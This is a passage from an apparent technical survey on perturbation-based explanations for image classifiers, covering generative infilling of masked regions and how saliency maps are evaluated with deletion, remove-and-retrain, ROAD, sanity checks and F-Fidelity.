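| Removed | Score with grey | Score with generated content |
|---|---|---|
| Bear | 0.95 | 0.95 |
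| Snow | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| Bear and snow | 0.05 | 0.095 |

The 0.86 is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05. With a threshold of 0.5, the smallest destroying region is just the snow if the baseline is grey, but the entire picture if the hole is filled with generated content. The entire picture includes the bear, which the classifier ignores.

A better generator would not solve this problem. If nine out of ten polar bears in the data stand on snow, a perfect model of the data gives the same 0.86. The result correctly answers the changed question, because the snow adds little information to what the bear already provides, but it doesn't show what the classifier uses. Finding that out requires a picture of a bear without snow, which a generator limited to plausible pictures will rarely produce.

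Generators can also restore an object when parts of it remain visible outside the mask. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) tried to remove three rose hips from a photograph using LaMa, a newer infilling network. The mask followed the outline of a superpixel and left slivers of red at the edge, from which LaMa redrew the rose hips almost perfectly. When Lindl and colleagues widened the mask by 8 pixels, LaMa filled the hole with background and the classifier's confidence dropped sharply.

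A wider mask has a drawback too, since it removes part of whatever lies next to the object. On 100 ImageNet images, LIME with LaMa had its best average saliency metric, −1.816, with 3 extra pixels. With 8 extra pixels the score was −1.692, closer to ordinary LIME's −1.625.

### A second model to check

Every explanation made with infilling depends on two models, the one being explained and the one that generates the fill, and a surprising result may come from either. For this reason, *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) leaves out infilling when it compares several ways to hide parts of a picture from a model that answers questions.

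FIDO illustrates the risk. It uses the contextual attention network, the one in Phang and colleagues' comparison that had learned to fill only rectangular holes. But FIDO's search begins by removing pixels at random with probability one half, which produces scattered holes that are not rectangular.

Lindl and colleagues measured this kind of mismatch by comparing 10,000 real photographs with 50,000 copies in which random superpixels had been replaced. They used the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far two sets of images differ in a classifier's internal descriptions of them. The distance was 6.7 when LaMa filled the superpixels, 30.5 when each was filled with its own mean colour, and 56.5 when they were filled by a reimplementation of the network that FIDO uses. For this classifier and these masks, the older generator's pictures were less like real photographs than pictures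 with flat patches of colour, so filling holes with a neural network doesn't guarantee familiar inputs.

The evidence on stability is mixed. Agarwal and Nguyen found that LIME's maps varied less between random sets of edited images when a generator filled the gaps. Lindl and colleagues found the opposite. They ranked the ten most important superpixels in ten repeated runs. Agreement between the rankings, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.89 for ordinary LIME, 0.85 with LaMa and 0.72 with the older network. One likely reason is that the filling for a superpixel depends on which other superpixels are missing, while its mean colour is always the same. The two studies used different settings and measured agreement differently, so neither result is conclusive.

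*MotionBench-XAI* (2026), a benchmark for models of movement over time, tests a generator by hiding a known part of the data and measuring how closely the generator's average filling matches it. The generator passes only if it does better than two controls, one of which is the same generator with everything hidden. This shows whether it uses the visible context. But a generator that recovers hidden content very well is also the kind most likely to put the evidence back, so passing this test doesn't make it a good tool for removing evidence.

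Another check is to repeat the experiment with a different generator. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) compares how people and AI models describe scenes after an object has been erased from the picture. The main experiments use a diffusion model to erase the objects. The researchers then remade all 1,306 edited scenes with an older type of generator, and their main conclusions held. They note that a generator may also alter the picture outside the mask, which would make it harder to attribute the result to the missing object.

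### Diffusion models

Diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion turn random noise into a picture in many small steps. They fill large and irregular holes much more realistically than the networks of 2018, but work from 2024 to 2026 shows that the main problems remain.

First, generative models often fill the hole with a different object instead of background. *ReMOVE* (2024) shows Stable Diffusion doing this when asked to erase an object, with results that change with the random seed. Some commercial tools did better. In a search for a destroying region, the new object could support the original class or a rival, and either would distort the score.

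Diffusion models also put removed objects back. *PixelMan* (2024), a method for moving objects within a picture, traces this to the model's attention mechanism. When one of several apples in a photograph is moved, information from the remaining apples can leak into the gap. In the photograph with two mugs, a generator could replace the hidden mug with a copy of the visible one.

*PixelMan* blocks attention from the gap to the object and to anything similar. This works for editing, where the user knows which object to remove. But a search for a destroying region is meant to find the evidence, so what to block isn't known in advance. Blocking attention this way also doesn't stop a generator from inferring snow from a polar bear. Picard and colleagues report the same difficulty with diffusion models and conclude that a baseline for testing explanations should not depend on the image.

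The approach is more convincing when people choose the region. In *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used Stable Diffusion to replace harbour seals with ice or water in 44 drone photographs. The seal detector then found nothing in 36 of them. They conclude that the detector relies on the shape of the seals rather than on their surroundings. They also put the original seals on new backgrounds, and the detector missed them in only 42 of 660 pictures, which supports this conclusion.

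These edits removed whole animals, so they don't show the smallest region the detector needs. The other eight photographs are also hard to interpret, because the remaining detections could be due to the detector itself or to seal-like shapes in the filling. When Aghakishiyeva and colleagues asked for boats in place of seals, 24 of the 44 edits contained no boat. In one pair of similar-looking replacements, the detector found nothing in the first and reported a seal with a confidence of 0.45 in the second.

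Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, had to work around several weaknesses of Stable Diffusion. They left out classes it couldn't generate and used patches of 16 by 16 pixels because it handled isolated pixels poorly. They also never replaced more than half of the image, since with larger holes it often added another object. A mask search would face the same restrictions, and the limit of half the image could be a problem because destroying regions can be large.

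Computing time is another obstacle. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues cite five days for 50,000 images on one graphics processor, or 8.6 seconds per image. FIDO needs at least four fillings in each of its 300 batches, so at that rate one explanation would take almost three hours. Faster diffusion models would shorten this considerably. Lindl and colleagues chose LaMa mainly because LIME typically needs 1,000 edited images per explanation.

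Some recent methods instead use diffusion models to show what could change the classifier's answer. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (2024) fills a chosen region while the classifier's gradient steers the content towards another class, and *MaskDiME* (2026) also uses such gradients to decide where to edit. Like a contrastive explanation, the resulting images can add evidence for the new class, so they don't show whether the answer would stay the same if the original evidence were merely missing.

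## How a found region is tested

Removing a destroying region and checking that the classifier's confidence falls is a weak test, because the region was selected for that effect. It is like testing a classifier on its own training images. A mask that fools the network passes as easily as one that covers the evidence. To learn more, an evaluator has to test the region under conditions that weren't used in the search, such as a different baseline or network, or use a case where the right answer is already known.

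### Removing pixels in order

Most later tests build on one by Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. They rank the parts of an image by a saliency map, remove them starting with the most important, and record the class score after each step. Each step replaced a square of 9 by 9 pixels with random values. After 100 steps, 15.7% of the image was gone. If $f_k$ is the score after $k$ of $L$ steps, the result for one image is

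$$\frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{k=0}^{L} (f_0 - f_k)$$

For the area over the perturbation curve, a higher value is better. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the deletion and insertion scores that Qi and colleagues later used to test I-GOS. Deletion continues until nothing is left, and its score is the area under the curve, so a lower value is better.

Suppose an image has five equal regions, and a saliency map ranks them. The table gives the class probability as an evaluator removes the regions one by one, starting from either end of the ranking.

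| Regions removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most important first | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Least important first | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.00 |

With straight lines between the points, the area under the first curve, the deletion score, is 0.21. Samek and colleagues' formula gives 0.65. The area under the second curve is 0.66. This is also the insertion score if both tests use the same baseline, because removing the three least important regions from a picture gives the same image as adding the two most important regions to an empty one.

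With a threshold of 0.5, removing the top region is enough to destroy the answer, but the curve doesn't show whether removing half of that region would have been enough. The curve also tests only sets of pixels that follow a single ranking. A mask of zeros and ones doesn't rank the pixels it removes, so the evaluator has to add a ranking.

Petsiuk and colleagues use black for deletion because the aim is "to fool the classifier as quickly as possible". Blurring a small area wouldn't do this, they say, because a good classifier can fill in the missing detail. A mask full of artefacts is very good at fooling the classifier quickly. For insertion they prefer blur, since an oval piece of photograph on a plain background might look like a balloon.

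On ImageNet with ResNet50, RISE scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. But RISE makes its maps by dimming random parts of the image to black, so the deletion test repeats the kind of edit that produced the map.

The two scores also favour different maps. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), sharp maps do better on deletion and spread-out maps do better on insertion, which is why the paper's own method leads on deletion and RISE leads on insertion. The paper recommends deletion because the early steps of that test stay close to the original photograph. Deletion is also the relevant score for a destroying region, while insertion tests whether a region is sufficient.

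Neither score separates the effect of lost evidence from missingness bias. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) finds that the score falls partly because removal leaves isolated pixels, and not only because information is gone. Samek and colleagues found a related problem that arises before any pixels are removed. They used a classifier trained on one collection of scene photographs. On that collection, gradient maps at first did clearly better than a random order, but on another collection they did worse. Samek and colleagues suspect that gradients are unreliable on photographs unlike the training data.

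### Training a new classifier on the edited images

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* to remove the effect of unfamiliar inputs. They take a saliency map for every training and test image and replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels with the average colour. They then train new ResNet-50 networks from scratch on the edited images and measure their accuracy. Lower accuracy indicates a better map. Testing 18 ways of making maps on three datasets, with a companion test that keeps the top pixels, took 540 edited datasets and 2,700 trained networks.

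A network can fail on edited images that still contain most of the information needed to classify them. When Hooker and colleagues removed 90% of the pixels at random from ImageNet images, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified only 0.5% of them correctly. A ResNet-50 retrained on images edited this way classified 63.5% correctly, compared with 76.7% for complete images.

The test was also checked on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information about the label. The worst possible ranking puts those four last. When inputs were removed in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, as it would with a good ranking. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until the other twelve inputs had been removed.

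On photographs, three well-known methods did no better than removing random pixels, and often did worse: gradient maps, integrated gradients, and guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on the backward pass. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of the image, didn't help either. Two variants did far better than random removal. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the values before averaging, and VarGrad takes their variance.

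Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two variants seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered over the image. That may explain much of the two variants' success. Neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so a retrained network can compensate for scattered missing pixels but not for one large missing region. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that the test is biased towards blurry maps.

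In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), extremal perturbations and Grad-CAM did slightly better than the paper's own, finer maps on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Smoothing the finer maps removed the difference.

Hooker and colleagues concede that the retrained network is not the one being explained. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original network too. If it doesn't fall, either the pixels didn't matter or other pixels contain the same information.

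That last possibility is a serious problem for destroying regions. For the classifier that recognises polar bears by the snow, a correct map marks the snow. But a new network trained after the snow is removed from every photograph learns to recognise the bear instead. Its accuracy hardly changes, so the correct map scores no better than a useless one.

The masking models of Phang and colleagues passed the remove-and-retrain test, since accuracy fell steeply when the marked pixels were removed. It fell further for masks trained alongside a changing classifier. Those masks are meant to cover everything any classifier could use, so the test favours them over masks that explain one particular classifier. As Hase and colleagues point out, the test also scores a whole collection of maps at once, so it can't show whether the region found for one photograph is right.

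### When the shape of the hole gives away the class

A retrained network can learn from the masked areas as well as from the rest of the image. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object and the evaluator paints it grey, so the new network can answer by detecting which side is grey. Its accuracy stays high, and the map gets a poor score even though it marked the correct region.

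Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured how well a network could classify photographs from the masks alone, without any of the pixels. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the complete pictures.

They analyse this with mutual information, $I$, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let $x'$ be the edited image, $C$ the class and $M$ the mask. Then

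$$I(x';C) = I(x';C \mid M) + I(M;C) - I(M;C \mid x')$$

The left side limits the accuracy a retrained network can reach. The first term on the right is the class information in the visible pixels, which the test is supposed to measure. The second is the class information in the mask's shape. The third is the class information the mask would add for someone who has already seen the edited image. With a flat grey fill, anyone can read the mask off the image, so the third term is zero and the mask's information counts in full. In the left-or-right task, with both sides equally likely, the mask alone provides one bit, which is enough for perfect accuracy.

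Their remedy is to fill the holes so that they are hard to find. Each missing pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones 1/12. If the direct neighbours have a brightness of 90 and the diagonal ones 120, the pixel becomes 60 + 40 = 100 before noise is added. Where neighbours are missing too, a program solves the equations for all the missing pixels together.

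To see whether this made the test more consistent, Rong and colleagues ranked eight kinds of saliency map under different versions of it. The table gives the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Versions compared | Fixed colour | Average of neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Most against least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most against least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
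| With against without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With against without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Retraining now made little difference to the ranking, so the resulting test, ROAD (remove and debias), omits it. ROAD took 33 seconds per method, compared with 65 minutes for remove-and-retrain.

Leaked labels can't be the whole reason for the improvement, because agreement rose just as much without retraining, when the network could not learn to infer labels from the holes. A more likely reason in that case is that the smoother images are closer to those the network was trained on. The eight maps were also similar in method, four based on integrated gradients and four on guided backpropagation, so the result may not extend to optimised masks. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* finds the bias towards blurry maps in ROAD too.

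Some disagreement between the two orders of removal remained, and Rong and colleagues doubt that perfect agreement is desirable. The difference between destroying and sufficient regions supports their doubt. In the photograph with two mugs, a map of one mug should score badly when the most important pixels are removed first and well when the least important are removed first.

### Replacing the network's weights with random ones

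In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) keep the image fixed and replace the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the last to the first. They make a new saliency map after each step. If a method explains what the network has learned, its map should change a great deal.

Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed when the network's weights were randomised, but guided backpropagation produced nearly the same map even when all the weights were random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. In a related test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise the training images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the picture.

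The experiment also shows that judging maps by eye can be misleading. After several layers had become random, the integrated-gradients map of a bird still showed the bird's outline, but its pattern of positive and negative values had lost almost all resemblance to the original as soon as the top layers changed.

Phang and colleagues' masking models passed this test, but it is fairly easy for optimised masks. A random network usually has no confident answer to destroy, so the search is bound to behave differently. Artefacts also pass. The swirls that stopped GoogLeNet from recognising a cup depended on that network's weights, so there is no reason to expect the same swirls after the weights change. Passing is therefore only a weak sign that a region contains the evidence for the prediction, although failing is a good reason to doubt a method.

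Whether a method fails this test can depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on specially designed images, and guided backpropagation, which had failed earlier, passed.

### Boxes drawn by people

A classifier may rely on the background, such as the snow around the polar bears or, in an example from Petsiuk and colleagues, the road under a car. A map that correctly highlights this background can therefore do badly in the pointing game and have a high localisation error.

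Even a map that covers the object exactly can be a poor explanation. Samek and colleagues show a handwritten 3 with the whole digit highlighted. A person might draw the same outline, but it doesn't explain why the classifier labeled the image "3" and not "8". Part of the reason lies outside the digit, in the gaps on the left where an 8 would have strokes.

Measures based on human annotation can conflict with each other. Of Phang and colleagues' six single-objective masking models, the one with the highest localisation error scored best when they compared masks with human outlines pixel by pixel.

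### Evidence planted in advance

The most direct way to catch an artefact is to build a task where the location of the evidence is known. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* puts two things in each image, such as a digit and a shape. One network learns to name the digit and another the shape. When both receive the same image, a correct map should mark the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. Gradient maps and guided backpropagation both did this. Phang and colleagues mention similar datasets from 2019, in which Yang and Kim combined foreground objects with different backgrounds.

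With such images, a mask with marks scattered over the irrelevant object counts as wrong, no matter how far the score falls. These images also avoid the snow problem, because the evaluator decides what the label depends on.

These tests have limits. If a network recognizes a digit from one corner, the correct smallest destroying region covers only that corner and overlaps poorly with the full digit. The network may also learn a shortcut that its designer overlooked. The result applies to a network trained on artificial pictures, while the network that needs explaining was trained on photographs.

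FunnyBirds, a benchmark of computer-generated birds, avoids part of this difficulty. An evaluator can redraw a bird without its beak or a wing, which removes that evidence without leaving a hole in the image. *OMENN* (2024) reports the highest overall score on this benchmark for its own method, using a vision transformer.

### Removing only part of the region

In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) look for a compromise between testing the original network and training a new one for every method. They fine-tune the classifier once, on images with random pixels missing, up to a fixed share of the image. To test a region, they remove a random part of it, never more than that share, so the edited images resemble those used in fine-tuning. Because the fine-tuning masks are random, the network can't learn from them to infer the class from which pixels are missing.

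To check whether a test ranks saliency maps correctly, they also took a reasonable map and replaced 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of it with noise, which gives six maps whose correct order is known. In the table, 1 means that a test recovered this order when removing the marked pixels, and −1 means that it reversed the order.

| Test | CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared |
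|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain removal | −0.81 | 0.68 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Remove-and-retrain | −0.99 | 0.66 | −0.63 | 0.83 |
| Partial removal, no fine-tuning | −0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On CIFAR-100, plain removal and remove-and-retrain both wrongly ranked the noisier Grad-CAM maps higher. Zheng and colleagues attribute plain removal's failure to unfamiliar inputs, and remove-and-retrain's to leaked labels and training problems. Noise also breaks a compact region into scattered pixels, and removing scattered pixels is especially damaging to a network that hasn't learned to handle the gaps. All four tests ranked the maps correctly on both datasets when they kept the marked pixels and removed the others.

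F-Fidelity can also estimate how large a region should be. Suppose 100 pixels matter equally and the map ranks them at the top. The test removes half of the chosen region, up to 50 pixels. From a region of 60 pixels it removes 30 important pixels, and from a region of 100 it removes 50. From a region of 200 it still removes 50, but on average only 25 of them are important. The effect is therefore greatest at 100 pixels, the true size. Zheng and colleagues prove this for cases where the pixels fall into clear levels of importance and the map ranks them correctly.

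The limit on removal makes it harder to test destroying regions, which can be large. In the photograph with two mugs, deleting a random half of the pixels in both mugs probably leaves enough of each to recognise, so the test could reject a region whose complete removal destroys the answer. The fine-tuned network also differs somewhat from the original, though less than a network trained from scratch.

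### Which methods lead

Which method scores best depends on the test. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) ran deletion and insertion on three datasets. On ImageNet, RISE had the best insertion score, 0.50, compared with 0.28 for both LRP and DeepLIFT, two methods that pass the class score back through the network and divide it among the pixels. LRP and DeepLIFT tied for the best deletion score, where lower is better, with 0.014 compared with 0.044 for RISE. The table includes these results alongside the others.

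| Test | Images | Best in the comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important first, random fill | ImageNet and two sets of scenes | LRP | Samek and colleagues |
| Deletion and insertion | ImageNet | RISE | Petsiuk and colleagues |
| Deletion | ImageNet | LRP and DeepLIFT | *Benchmarking and Survey* |
| Remove-and-retrain | ImageNet | VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared | Hooker and colleagues |
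| Remove-and-retrain | CIFAR-10 | Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations | *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* |
| ROAD, integrated gradients only | CIFAR-10 | SmoothGrad | Rong and colleagues |

Each study compared a different set of methods, so some of these results could be compatible, but those for SmoothGrad are harder to reconcile. Hooker and colleagues found it no better than chance. Rong and colleagues compared four versions of integrated gradients and ranked SmoothGrad last when they removed the most important pixels and filled the gaps with a fixed colour. When they used the same maps but filled the gaps from neighbouring pixels, SmoothGrad came first, and VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared came last.

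Few of these comparisons include optimised masks, and even fewer include masks made to destroy an answer. Extremal perturbations did well on CIFAR-10, but in a test that favours smooth maps. On Hsieh and colleagues' digits, the deletion game beat a random order only with a black fill. These results are little evidence for ranking destroying masks against other methods.

Sarpong and Commey report that studies on the same benchmarks still reach incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. They also cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff's *Decoupling pixel flipping and occlusion strategy for consistent XAI benchmarks* (2024) aims for rankings of methods that don't depend on how the pixels are removed.

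*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes Samek and colleagues' test as a check on whether a ranking agrees with the model's behaviour under the particular edits used. If that is right, tests using a grey fill and a neighbour fill measure different things about the same network, so SmoothGrad can be last on one and first on the other without either test being wrong.
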